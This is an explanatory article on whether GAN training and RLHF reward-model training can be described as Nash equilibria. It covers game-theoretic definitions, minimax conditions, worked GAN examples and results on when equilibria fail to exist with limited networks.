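# Are GANs and reward-model training Nash equilibria?

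## What are a GAN, a reward model and a Nash equilibrium?

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that learn by competing. The generator produces artificial data, such as images, and the discriminator estimates the probability that a given item is real. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method and described it as a two-player game. The goal of training is usually called a Nash equilibrium, a game theory term for a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing its own strategy alone.

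Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way of training a language model to give answers that people like. The language model writes responses and another network, the reward model, scores them, much as one network in a GAN produces samples and the other judges them. Because of this similarity, people are tempted to describe RLHF in the same terms as a GAN. Whether those terms fit depends on definitions that people tend to blur when they talk about "competing networks".

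### Games and equilibria

A two-player game gives each player a set of strategies and a payoff function, which assigns a number to every pair of strategies. *Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks* (Oliehoek, Savani and colleagues, 2018) uses $u_i$ for the payoff of player $i$. The game is zero-sum if $u_1(s_1, s_2) = -u_2(s_1, s_2)$ for every pair, so one player's gain is always an equal loss for the other. In a general-sum game, the payoffs need not be opposed, and a single change can help or hurt both players.

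A best response is the strategy that does best against a given, fixed strategy of the other player. In a Nash equilibrium $(s_1^*, s_2^*)$ each strategy is a best response to the other:

$$u_1(s_1^*, s_2^*) \ge u_1(s_1, s_2^*) \quad \text{and} \quad u_2(s_1^*, s_2^*) \ge u_2(s_1^*, s_2) \quad \text{for all } s_1, s_2.$$

A Nash equilibrium need not be a good outcome for the players. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to defect, even though both would do better if they both cooperated.

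Some games have no equilibrium in single choices. In matching pennies, for example, two players each put down a coin, heads up or tails up. If the coins match, one player (the matcher) wins a penny from the other (the mismatcher). If they differ, the mismatcher wins a penny from the matcher. In each of the four possible pairs of choices, the loser could have won by turning over their own coin, so no pair is an equilibrium.

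The game does have an equilibrium if players can randomise. A pure strategy is a single choice, a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over choices, and the payoff of a mixed strategy is an average. Suppose the mismatcher shows heads with probability $q$. The matcher then expects $2q - 1$ from heads and $1 - 2q$ from tails. Unless $q = 1/2$, one of these is better and she should always play it, but then the mismatcher can beat her every time. At $q = 1/2$ she is indifferent, and the same calculation applies to her own probability of heads, so the equilibrium is for both players to toss a fair coin. *Nash equilibria in human sensorimotor interactions explained by Q-learning with intrinsic costs* also notes this equilibrium when comparing matching pennies with the prisoner's dilemma. In any game, a player who mixes in equilibrium is indifferent between the choices she mixes, because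 Nash (1951) showed that a player in equilibrium puts probability only on pure strategies that are best responses.

*Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) proves that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed. One combination of strategies "counters" another if each player's strategy in the first is the best possible response to the other players' strategies in the second. An equilibrium is a combination that counters itself, and a fixed-point theorem guarantees that one exists. In a two-player zero-sum game, each player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium. Oliehoek and colleagues also cite the result that, in these games, combining one player's strategy from one equilibrium with the opponent's strategy from another gives an equilibrium too. Neither property need hold in general-sum games, so it can matter a good deal which equilibrium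 the players reach.

For zero-sum games there is also a number that measures how far a pair of strategies is from equilibrium. Let $f(x, y)$ be the payoff that one player, choosing $x$, minimises and the other, choosing $y$, maximises. The duality gap is

$$DG(x, y) = \max_{y'} f(x, y') - \min_{x'} f(x', y).$$

The current payoff $f(x, y)$ lies between the two terms, so the gap is the total that the two players could gain by switching to best responses. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, every pair of pure strategies has a gap of 2, since the winner has nothing to gain and the loser could turn a loss of one penny into a win of one. If the players show heads with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the gap is $|2p - 1| + |2q - 1|$, which is zero only when both probabilities are $1/2$. *A domain agnostic measure for monitoring and evaluating GANs*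 (2018) proposed using the gap to score GANs. Computing it requires both best responses. For neural networks, finding these exactly means finding the extremes of non-convex functions. *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training* (2020) points out that this is NP-hard, meaning roughly that no known method does it efficiently in every case.

### Who moves first

The players in matching pennies reveal their coins at the same moment. If the mismatcher had to put his coin down first, in full view, the matcher would copy it and win. If she had to go first, she would lose. With $f$ as the matcher's payoff, and pure strategies only,

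$$\min_x \max_y f(x, y) = 1 \quad \text{while} \quad \max_y \min_x f(x, y) = -1.$$

In both max-min and min-max, the player who moves first performs the outer operation. Moving second is never a disadvantage in a zero-sum game, because the second player has seen the first player's choice. Max-min is therefore never larger than min-max, and here it is smaller.

When players move in order, the usual solution concept is the Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader commits first, knowing that the follower will respond optimally. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2020) defines it for a minimising leader as a pair $(x^*, y^*)$ where $y^*$ maximises $f(x^*, \cdot)$ and $x^*$ minimises $\phi(x) = \max_y f(x, y)$. The leader judges each alternative $x$ by the payoff after the follower's best reply to it, rather than against a fixed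 $y^*$ as in a Nash equilibrium. With the mismatcher as leader, matching pennies has two Stackelberg equilibria in pure strategies (both coins heads, both coins tails) even though it has no pure Nash equilibrium. Jin and colleagues show that a Stackelberg equilibrium always exists when the payoff is continuous and the strategy sets are compact, which in ordinary finite-dimensional space means closed and bounded. They also argue that a standard GAN is a sequential game with the generator as leader, and they define local versions of both equilibrium concepts for players who can only search nearby.

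The minimax theorem gives conditions under which the order of moves makes no difference. John von Neumann proved a version for finite zero-sum games in mixed strategies in 1928. In the form most useful here, the conditions are that

- each player's strategy set is convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points) and compact;
- the payoff is continuous, convex in the minimising player's strategy and concave in the maximising player's strategy.

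Then min-max equals max-min, and a Nash equilibrium in pure strategies exists. Sion (1958), in *On General Minimax Theorems*, proved the equality under weaker assumptions. For the minimising player, he required only that the strategies keeping the payoff at or below any given level form a convex set. For the maximising player, he required the same of the strategies keeping it at or above any given level. He also replaced continuity with a one-sided version called semicontinuity, and gave an example on the unit square, with payoffs of only 0 and 1, where min-max is 1 and max-min is 0 because semicontinuity fails.

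Matching pennies shows why the convexity conditions matter. The set {heads, tails} is two isolated points, so the theorem does not cover pure strategies. Mixing fills in the interval between them, the payoff becomes $(2p - 1)(2q - 1)$, which is linear in each probability separately, and the theorem applies. Without these conditions, even a smooth payoff can lack a pure-strategy equilibrium. In Jin and colleagues' example, $f(x, y) = \sin(x + y)$, the minimising player can bring the payoff to −1 whatever $y$ is, and the maximising player can bring it to 1 whatever $x$ is, so at least one player can always do better by changing strategy. As a function of the networks' weights, a GAN's payoff is in general neither convex for the generator nor concave for the discriminator, and Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, therefore warns that the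 classical conditions for swapping min and max do not hold.

### The GAN game

The generator is a function $G$ with weights $\theta_g$. It takes a vector $z$ of random noise and turns it into an artificial item $G(z)$. The discriminator is a function $D$ with weights $\theta_d$, and $D(x)$ is its estimate of the probability that $x$ came from the real data. Goodfellow and colleagues set the two against each other over one shared quantity:

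$$\min_G \max_D V(D, G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

The first term is high when the discriminator gives real items a high probability of being real, and the second is high when it gives artificial items a low one. A perfect discriminator would bring $V$ to its upper limit of 0. If the discriminator gave every item a probability of one half, $V$ would be $-\log 4$, about −1.39, whatever the generator did. The generator affects only the second term, which it lowers by producing items that the discriminator mistakes for real ones.

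In game terms, a pure strategy is one setting of a network's weights. A generator with fixed weights is therefore a pure strategy even though its output is random, because the randomness is part of how that one generator produces its output. A mixed strategy for the generator would be a probability distribution over weight settings, which amounts to picking a generator at random from a collection.

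Most machine learning is plain optimisation, but the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes GAN training as a game because each network's loss depends on both networks' weights, while each network can adjust only its own. The solution to an optimisation problem is a minimum. GAN training has two losses, and each network controls only some of the weights, so there is no single function to minimise.

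The standard training method is gradient descent-ascent, in which one player steps down, and the other up, the gradient of a shared objective. Goodfellow and colleagues proceeded like this. They drew a small batch of noise vectors and a small batch of real items, and moved the discriminator's weights a short way in the direction that raised $V$. After $k$ such steps they drew fresh noise and moved the generator's weights one step in the direction that lowered $V$. Then they repeated the whole cycle. Training the discriminator all the way to its best response before each generator step would have matched the theory better, but it costs too much computation and, on a finite dataset, leads to overfitting. In their experiments they used $k = 1$. Jin and colleagues write the general scheme as

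$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \frac{\eta}{\gamma} \nabla_x f(x_t, y_t), \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta \nabla_y f(x_t, y_t),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\gamma$ says how much faster the maximising player moves. A large $\gamma$ keeps the discriminator close to a (local) best response, as a follower's strategy should be. In neither update does a player allow for the other's reply, and the process can settle into a cycle instead of a point.

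The zero-sum objective works badly early in training, when the discriminator easily spots artificial items. If $D(G(z)) = 0.01$, the slope of $\log(1 - D)$ with respect to the discriminator's raw score (before conversion into a probability) is only 0.01 in size, so the generator gets almost no signal. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested training the generator to maximise $\log D(G(z))$, whose slope at the same point is 0.99. This "non-saturating" loss pushes the generator in a similar direction, but it is no longer the negative of the discriminator's loss. According to the tutorial, the game is then no longer zero-sum and no single value function describes it. The duality gap and the minimax theorem both assume one shared payoff, so they do not apply to this game without modification.

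### Reward models and RLHF

The tutorial compares GANs with reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system takes actions and learns from numerical rewards. The generator's outputs are its actions, and the discriminator's verdicts are its rewards. The tutorial lists two differences from traditional reinforcement learning: the generator's training can use the gradients of the reward function as well as its values, and the reward function keeps changing as the discriminator learns.

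RLHF is reinforcement learning with a learned reward. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) applied it to the language model GPT-3 in three stages to produce the InstructGPT models. Human judges preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

1. Supervised fine-tuning. The language model learns to imitate good responses written by people.
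2. Reward-model training. People compare responses to the same prompt, and a second network learns to give single responses numerical scores that agree with the comparisons.
3. Reinforcement learning. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the language model so that its responses score highly.

The language model in the last stage is called the policy. It is a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$.

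What links comparisons to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of choice from 1952. As Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, set it out, the probability that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$ is

$$p(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y) - r(x, y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}},$$

where $r$ is the reward. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 about 95%. Only differences count, so adding the same constant to all scores for a prompt changes nothing. Training picks the reward model that makes the recorded comparisons most probable. With $y^w$ for the response a person chose and $y^l$ for the one they rejected, that amounts to minimising the loss

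$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\, y^w,\, y^l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^w) - r(x, y^l)\big)\Big].$$

Like the discriminator's loss, this is the loss of an ordinary two-class classifier. A discriminator's label records whether an item came from the dataset or the generator, while a reward model's label records which of two responses a person preferred.

The policy then maximises the estimated reward $\hat r$, minus a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference policy $\pi^{\text{ref}}$, usually the model from the supervised stage:

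$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[\hat r(x, y)] - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}_x(\pi \,\|\, \pi^{\text{ref}})\Big].$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, is the average of $\log \big(\pi(y \mid x) / \pi^{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as the policy favours responses that the reference would rarely give. The coefficient $\tau$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. Without the penalty, the policy could drift towards responses unlike anything in the comparisons, for which the reward model's scores are unreliable.

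In one-shot RLHF, the basic procedure, developers freeze the reward model before the policy starts to learn. In iterative RLHF, they repeatedly refit the reward model on the policy's new outputs and train the policy again, which looks more like the alternating training of a GAN. Having two networks does not by itself make either version a game in the sense defined above.

### What "GAN training is a Nash equilibrium" can mean

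Training is a process and a Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, so training cannot literally be an equilibrium. People who call it one may mean that the game has an equilibrium, that training reaches one, or that a certain pair of trained networks is at one. These claims need different evidence. If either of the last two is true, the first must be too, but a game can have an equilibrium that training never finds.

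Whether an equilibrium exists depends on the payoffs and the strategy sets, and can be determined without training anything. For example, the tutorial describes the equilibrium that a GAN has if both networks have sufficient capacity. In that equilibrium, generated items follow the same distribution as the real data, and the discriminator outputs one half for every input.

Whether training reaches an equilibrium depends on the algorithm, not just on whether an equilibrium exists. *Associative Adversarial Networks* (2016) claims in passing that GAN training does reach one, describing it as gradient steps that improve both networks and end by "eventually reaching a Nash equilibrium". Matching pennies has an equilibrium, but players who take turns choosing a pure best response never reach it. If both coins start heads up, the mismatcher switches to tails, the matcher follows, the mismatcher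 switches back to heads, the matcher follows, and the cycle repeats. This example shows that the claim about GAN training needs its own proof or test, but not that the training fails, because gradient steps change strategies more gradually.

Whether a given pair of trained networks is at an equilibrium is a question about their particular weights, however training reached those weights. For a zero-sum GAN, the exact duality gap would answer it, but in practice one can only estimate the gap, using gradient methods to search for a better discriminator and a better generator. Because the search can miss improvements, the estimate is at most the true gap, apart from sampling error. A clearly positive estimate therefore rules out an equilibrium, but an estimate near zero may mean only that the search got stuck. *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) objects that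 monitoring by duality gap assumes that GANs converge to Nash equilibria, which they may not do, especially on high-dimensional data.

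## When is a GAN's solution exactly a Nash equilibrium?

Goodfellow and colleagues proved their main result for an idealised GAN, in which the generator can choose any probability distribution over items and the discriminator can choose any function that assigns each item a probability. The players choose these directly rather than through network weights. This game has a Nash equilibrium, which is easy to find with a little algebra.

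### The ideal game

Let $p(x)$ be the density of the real data at item $x$, and $q(x)$ the density of the generator's output. The payoff from the previous section then becomes a single integral:

$$V(q, D) = \int \big[\,p(x) \log D(x) + q(x) \log(1 - D(x))\,\big]\, dx.$$

Start with the discriminator's best response to a fixed $q$. Since $D$ can be any function, its value at one item does not restrict its value at another, so the discriminator can maximise the integrand at each item separately. Writing $y$ for $D(x)$, the slope of the integrand is $p/y - q/(1-y)$. It is zero when $y = p/(p+q)$, and this is a maximum because both logarithms are concave. Therefore

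$$D^*(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x) + q(x)}.$$

An item that is twice as common in the data as in the generator's output gets a probability of 2/3.

Now put $D^*$ back into $V$. Let $m = (p+q)/2$ be the even mixture of the two distributions. Then $\log D^* = \log(p/m) - \log 2$ and $\log(1 - D^*) = \log(q/m) - \log 2$, so

$$\max_D V(q, D) = -\log 4 + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, m) = -\log 4 + 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p, q).$$

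The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is the average of the two KL divergences. It is zero only when $p = q$, and it reaches its maximum of $\log 2$ when the two distributions do not overlap. Against the best discriminator, the payoff therefore ranges from $-\log 4$ (about −1.386) to 0. The generator minimises the payoff by choosing $q = p$, and the best discriminator then outputs one half everywhere.

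This argument solves the min-max problem, so it finds the Stackelberg equilibrium with the generator as leader. For a Nash equilibrium, the generator must also be unable to gain by changing $q$ while the discriminator stays fixed at $D = 1/2$. This holds because $V = -\log 4$ for every $q$ when $D = 1/2$. Since $D = 1/2$ is also a best response to $q = p$, the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

*Fictitious GAN* (Ge, Xia and colleagues, 2018) states that this equilibrium is the only one. In any equilibrium of a zero-sum game, the minimising player's strategy must solve the min-max problem, and only $q = p$ does. The discriminator must then output one half wherever there are data. *A Mathematical Introduction to Generative Adversarial Nets (GAN)* (2020) extends the result to distributions without densities, with $D = 1/2$ almost everywhere on the data. Where there are no data, the discriminator can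 output anything up to one half. If it went higher, the generator could gain by producing those items.

### An example with two outcomes

Suppose that there are only two possible items, and that the data contain them with probabilities (0.7, 0.3) while the generator produces them with probabilities (0.4, 0.6). The best discriminator outputs $0.7/1.1 \approx 0.64$ for the first item and $0.3/0.9 \approx 0.33$ for the second. The payoff is

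$$0.7 \log 0.64 + 0.3 \log 0.33 + 0.4 \log 0.36 + 0.6 \log 0.67 \approx -1.294,$$

using unrounded values of $D$. This is 0.092 above the equilibrium value of −1.386, which is twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two distributions.

The discriminator cannot improve on this, but the generator can. The generator's part of the payoff is an average of $\log(1 - 0.64) \approx -1.01$ for the first item and $\log(1 - 0.33) \approx -0.41$ for the second, weighted by how often it produces each. This average is lowest when it produces only the first item. That lowers the payoff to −1.658, so the original pair is not an equilibrium, and its duality gap is about 0.364.

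| Generator | Discriminator | Payoff $V$ | Who could gain by changing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.6) | (0.64, 0.33) | −1.294 | Generator |
| (1, 0) | (0.64, 0.33) | −1.658 | Discriminator |
| (1, 0) | (0.41, 1) | −1.152 | Generator |
| (0.7, 0.3) | (0.5, 0.5) | −1.386 | Neither |

A payoff of −1.658 seems better for the generator than the equilibrium payoff, but only because the discriminator has not yet responded. Once it does, the payoff becomes −1.152, which is worse for the generator than where it started. The generator's best response is then to produce only the second item. Ge and colleagues show that players who keep choosing best responses in this kind of game swing between the two extremes.

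The generator originally produced too little of the first item, but its best response was to raise that item's share to 1 rather than stop at 0.7. Best responses typically overshoot like this. *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (Barnett, 2018) proves that if the discriminator is continuous and the space of items is compact, the generator's best response maps every noise vector to an item with the highest score. If only one item has the highest score, the generator's best response is to produce only that item.

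At the equilibrium, the generator is indifferent between matching the data and always producing the same item. Against $D = 1/2$, the distributions (0.7, 0.3), (0.4, 0.6) and (1, 0) all give a payoff of −1.386. The generator's output is still varied because $D = 1/2$ is a best response only if it matches the data. The same reasoning explains why both players flip fair coins in matching pennies.

Because of this indifference, the order of moves matters even though min-max and max-min have the same value in the ideal game. If the generator moves first, it must match the data distribution to be optimal. If the discriminator moves first, it outputs one half for every item, and then every generator is optimal, including, as Barnett points out, one that always produces the same item. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* suggests that this may help explain mode collapse, a common failure in which a GAN produces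 only a few kinds of output. Gradient training does not clearly favour either order, but according to the tutorial it often behaves like max-min.

### From distributions to network weights

The ideal game meets the convexity conditions of the minimax theorem. A mixture of two distributions is a distribution and an average of two discriminators is a discriminator, so both players choose from convex sets. The payoff is linear in $q$, and therefore convex, and it is concave in $D$ because $\log D$ and $\log(1 - D)$ are. The logarithms are unbounded, so the theorem's other conditions need more care, but the explicit solution above makes the theorem unnecessary here. Goodfellow and colleagues also use convexity in $q$ to prove that the generator converges to the data distribution if it changes $q$ in small enough steps and the discriminator reaches its best response before each step.

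Neither property carries over to weights in general, because averaging two networks' weights doesn't usually average the discriminators' outputs or mix the generators' distributions. Suppose a generator has a single weight $\theta$, ignores its noise and always outputs $\theta$. Mixing the distributions for $\theta = -1$ and $\theta = 1$ gives −1 half the time and 1 the other half, but averaging the weights gives 0 every time. If the discriminator outputs 0.5 at −1 and at 1, but only 0.1 at 0, the generator's part of the payoff is $\log 0.5 \approx -0.69$ at both ends and $\log 0.9 \approx -0.11$ in the middle. The payoff is therefore not convex in $\theta$, since a convex function can't be higher in the middle than at both ends.

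The discriminator's payoff may not be concave in its weights if the network has a hidden layer. In a network with two hidden units, swapping the units along with their connections changes the weights but not the function. Halfway between these two settings of the weights, the units are identical, so the network can do no more than one with a single hidden unit. If the task needs two units, the payoff is lower at the midpoint than at both ends, which is impossible for a concave function. The payoff is still concave for a discriminator with no hidden layer, which only converts a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability.

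*Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (2016) defines the Nash equilibrium over the two networks' weights, and reports that no known algorithm could feasibly find one with such non-convex costs. The equilibrium can still exist without convexity. Suppose the generator has weights that reproduce the data exactly, and the discriminator has weights that give one half everywhere. Each strategy is a best response to the other among all possible strategies, so it is also a best response among the smaller set that a network can represent. The convergence proof no longer applies, however, because it relied on changing $q$ directly.

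Uniqueness can fail too. If a discriminator can measure only the average brightness of a photograph, any generator that matches the real distribution of brightness forms a Nash equilibrium with $D = 1/2$, even if it produces only plain grey squares. The discriminator cannot improve because the brightness distributions are identical, and the generator cannot improve because, as before, its payoff is the same whatever it produces. An equilibrium therefore shows that the generator has matched the data only if the discriminator can detect the mismatches.

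### The generator loss used in practice

The derivation above uses the zero-sum objective, but people rarely train generators on it. Fedus, Rosca and colleagues (2017), in *Many Paths to Equilibrium*, note that the published experiments in the original GAN work used the non-saturating loss, and that it became the default afterwards. The discriminator's objective stays the same, while the generator minimises

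$$J_G = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}[\log D(x)].$$

The game is then general-sum, so a single change can hurt both players. For example, if the discriminator gave every item a 0.01 probability of being real, its payoff would fall from −1.39 at the equilibrium to about −4.6, because it would be badly wrong about the real items. The generator's payoff, $-J_G$, would also fall, from −0.69 to about −4.6.

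Yet the equilibrium stays the same. Against $D = 1/2$ the generator's loss is $\log 2$ whatever it produces, so it cannot do better by changing its output, and the discriminator's best response to $q = p$ has not changed. Goodfellow and colleagues remark that the two objectives have the same fixed point. In the ideal game, this equilibrium is also still the only one. Both generator losses fall as $D$ rises, so under either loss the best response to a fixed discriminator is to produce only the items with the highest score. Since both players have the same best responses in the two games, the games have the same Nash equilibria. For a generator that cannot represent every distribution, the best responses to a non-constant discriminator may differ between the two losses, because the losses weight low-scoring items differently.

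*A Review on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) objects that the non-saturating loss is contradictory, because it pulls one divergence down while pushing another up. If the discriminator is always at its best response, the loss can indeed be written as

$$J_G = \log 2 + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, m),$$

which has divergences with opposite signs. But the difference between them is zero when $q = p$ and positive otherwise, so the minimum is still at the data distribution. In the two-outcome example the loss is 0.840 for the generator (0.4, 0.6), against 0.693 at the equilibrium. The objection may matter for how training behaves along the way, but it does not move the solution.

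The Jensen-Shannon divergence helps identify a GAN's equilibrium, but it doesn't describe the path that training takes. Fedus and colleagues trained a generator whose output lay on a line parallel to the line containing the data. Because the two distributions did not overlap, the divergence stayed at its maximum and provided no useful gradient, but a non-saturating GAN still moved its output onto the data.

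### Other kinds of GAN

The same reasoning works for many other GANs. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) replaces the logarithm with any increasing concave function $\phi$. When the generated and real data match, the discriminator maximises an average of $\phi(D) + \phi(1 - D)$. Because $\phi$ is concave, the maximum is $2\phi(1/2)$, reached at $D = 1/2$.

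In *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020) prove that two broad families of GANs have a Nash equilibrium when they are realisable, meaning that the generator can reproduce the data distribution exactly. A generator that does so forms a Nash equilibrium with some constant discriminator.

One family is the f-GANs, which generalise the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Each is based on a convex function $f$ with $f(1) = 0$, and its payoff is

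$$V(G, D) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}[f^*(D(x))], \qquad f^*(u) = \sup_t\,(ut - f(t)).$$

Here $D$ gives a score rather than a probability. If $q = p$, both averages are over the same distribution, so the discriminator can choose each item's score $u$ separately to maximise $u - f^*(u)$. This concave function has its maximum at $u = f'(1)$ for every item, so the best discriminator is a constant. All generators get the same payoff against a constant discriminator, so the generator cannot gain by changing either. The original GAN fits this pattern if one rewrites its discriminator's output $D$ as the score $\log(2D)$. The constant is then $f'(1) = 0$, which corresponds to $D = 1/2$.

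The other family is the Wasserstein GANs. In the usual version, the payoff is $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}[D(x)]$, and the discriminator's scores for two items cannot differ by more than the distance between them. With the best such discriminator, the payoff is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. When $q = p$, the payoff is zero for every discriminator, so all of them are best responses. A constant discriminator also leaves the generator indifferent, so $q = p$ with any constant discriminator is a Nash equilibrium. If the score varied, a sufficiently flexible generator could gain by moving its output towards items with higher scores.

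### What the equilibrium means with a finite dataset

The derivation treats $p$ as known, but real training has only a finite dataset, so it averages over the training items instead of over $p$. This is equivalent to replacing $p$ with a distribution that gives each training item equal probability. The derivation still works, but the equilibrium generator now reproduces the training set. Farnia and Ozdaglar object that such an equilibrium is of little interest for learning, since the generator has only memorised its examples.

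The desired generator, which produces the true distribution, may not be in equilibrium. If that distribution is continuous, an unrestricted discriminator can output 1 on the training items and 0 everywhere else. The generator almost never produces an exact copy of a training item, so the payoff reaches its upper limit of 0. The generator could then gain by copying the training items.

Arora and colleagues show how large the discrepancy can be. They take a Gaussian distribution in $d$ dimensions with variance $1/d$ in each, so a typical point is about 1 away from the centre, and compare it with a sample whose size is at most polynomial in $d$. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two is $\log 2$, its maximum, and the Wasserstein distance is at least 1.1. A generator that memorised the sample would therefore look nearly perfect on the training data but be very far from the true distribution.

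There are reasons to think that GANs in practice do not simply copy their training data. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* argues that they resist overfitting because the generator never sees the training items and learns about them only through the discriminator. Goodfellow and colleagues displayed generated images beside their nearest training images to show that the network had not memorised them. But this evidence concerns the results of training in practice, and memorising the training data is still an equilibrium in theory. If anything, it suggests that these GANs had not reached that equilibrium.

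A more formal answer is to limit the discriminator. Arora and colleagues prove that if the number of training items grows slightly faster than the number of discriminator weights, the discriminator's best score on the sample is close to its best score on the true distributions. *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2017) reaches a similar conclusion for generators of any size. But a discriminator that is too limited might miss real differences. Zhang and colleagues find that even single-neuron networks can be enough to identify the true distribution when the measured distance is exactly zero, but Arora and colleagues warn that the distributions can still differ greatly when the distance is only close to zero. Limiting the discriminator also doesn't remove the memorising equilibrium, because no discriminator can distinguish the sample from the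 output of a generator that reproduces it exactly.

Farnia and Ozdaglar point out that leading GANs also regularise the generator, in ways that prevent it from reproducing the training set. Such a GAN is not realisable with respect to its training data, so their proposition does not apply, and the game may have no Nash equilibrium.

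## Does an equilibrium exist when the networks are limited?

The existence results for f-GANs and Wasserstein GANs assume that the generator can reproduce the data distribution exactly. Farnia and Ozdaglar prove that without this assumption there may be no Nash equilibrium, even when the data are normally distributed and the generator is linear.

### A generator with too little spread

In their theorem, the data have mean zero and the same standard deviation $\sigma > 1$ in every direction. The generator is $G(z) = Wz + u$, where $z$ is standard normal noise and the matrix $W$ cannot stretch any vector (its largest singular value is at most 1). The generator can therefore centre its output anywhere, but the output is always less spread out than the data. The cap on $W$ resembles spectral normalisation, a common way of regularising networks by limiting how much each layer can stretch its input.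 The theorem covers three kinds of GAN:

- f-GANs with an unrestricted discriminator have no Nash equilibrium if the noise has the same dimension as the data and $t^2 f''(t)$ never falls as $t$ grows. The original GAN qualifies, because there $t^2 f''(t) = t/(t+1)$.
- Second-order Wasserstein GANs (W2GANs), which measure the cost of moving probability by squared distance, have no Nash equilibrium. If the discriminator is a quadratic function, they have no local Nash equilibrium either.
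- Ordinary Wasserstein GANs have no Nash equilibrium when the data and the noise are one-dimensional.

At a local Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by slightly changing its own parameters. Every Nash equilibrium is also a local one, so the result for W2GANs with quadratic discriminators, which rules out local equilibria, is the strongest of these. It holds because the payoff is concave in the discriminator's parameters, so a discriminator that cannot improve by small changes is already a best response. A neural network discriminator could reach a setting that is only locally best, and the theorem does not rule out local equilibria of that kind.

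The one-dimensional Wasserstein case is simple enough to work out in full. Let the data be $N(0, 4)$, with standard deviation 2, and let the generator be $wz + u$ with $|w| \le 1$. In one dimension, the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another is to match them quantile by quantile, so the distance between the generator's output and the data is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|(2 - |w|)Z - u\big|, \qquad Z \sim N(0, 1).$$

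This is smallest at $u = 0$ and $w = 1$ (or $w = -1$, which gives the same output), where it equals $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$. The optimal discriminator against this generator is $D(x) = |x|$, because $\mathbb{E}|X| - \mathbb{E}|Z| \approx 1.60 - 0.80 = 0.80$. It gives higher scores to items further from zero, where real items are relatively more common.

If the discriminator stays fixed and the generator shifts its output by $u$, the payoff becomes $1.60 - \mathbb{E}|Z + u|$, which is about $0.80 - 0.40u^2$ for small $u$. The generator is trained to minimize the payoff, so any shift improves its result.

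| Shift $u$ | Payoff if the discriminator stays at $\lvert x\rvert$ | Payoff after the discriminator's best response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 1.17 |
| 3 | −1.40 | 3.00 |

The generator's best choice is $u = 0$ if the discriminator will respond to it. But if the discriminator stays fixed at $|x|$, $u = 0$ is the worst possible choice, and the generator has no best response because the payoff keeps falling as $u$ grows.

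Limiting $u$ would not create an equilibrium. The best discriminator against a generator centred at $u$ is $|x - c|$ with $c = 2u/(2 - |w|)$, so $c$ is on the same side of zero as $u$ and at least as far from zero. The generator can then gain by moving to the opposite end of its range. If $u = 0$, it gains by moving in either direction.

The proofs for the other GANs are similar. Because the data are more spread out than the generator's output, the generator's part of the payoff is an average of a function of $x$ that is lowest near some centre and curves upwards in every direction. (For W2GANs this may hold in only some directions, but one such direction is enough.) The generator maximises this average, and shifting the output one way or the other always raises it, so no choice of $u$ can be a best response. In the original GAN with the same data, for example, the best discriminator against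 $w = 1$, $u = 0$ gives an item at 0 a probability of 1/3 of being real, but an item at 3 a probability of 0.94. The generator can therefore gain by moving its output away from 0, including under the non-saturating loss.

### Limits that leave an equilibrium in place

An equilibrium can exist even when the generator cannot match the data. In a remark, Farnia and Ozdaglar reverse the inequalities, so that $\sigma < 1$ and $W$ cannot shrink any vector. The generator's output is then always too spread out. They show that in this case the Wasserstein GAN and W2GAN from the theorem have a Nash equilibrium, in which the generator is as close to the data as it can get.

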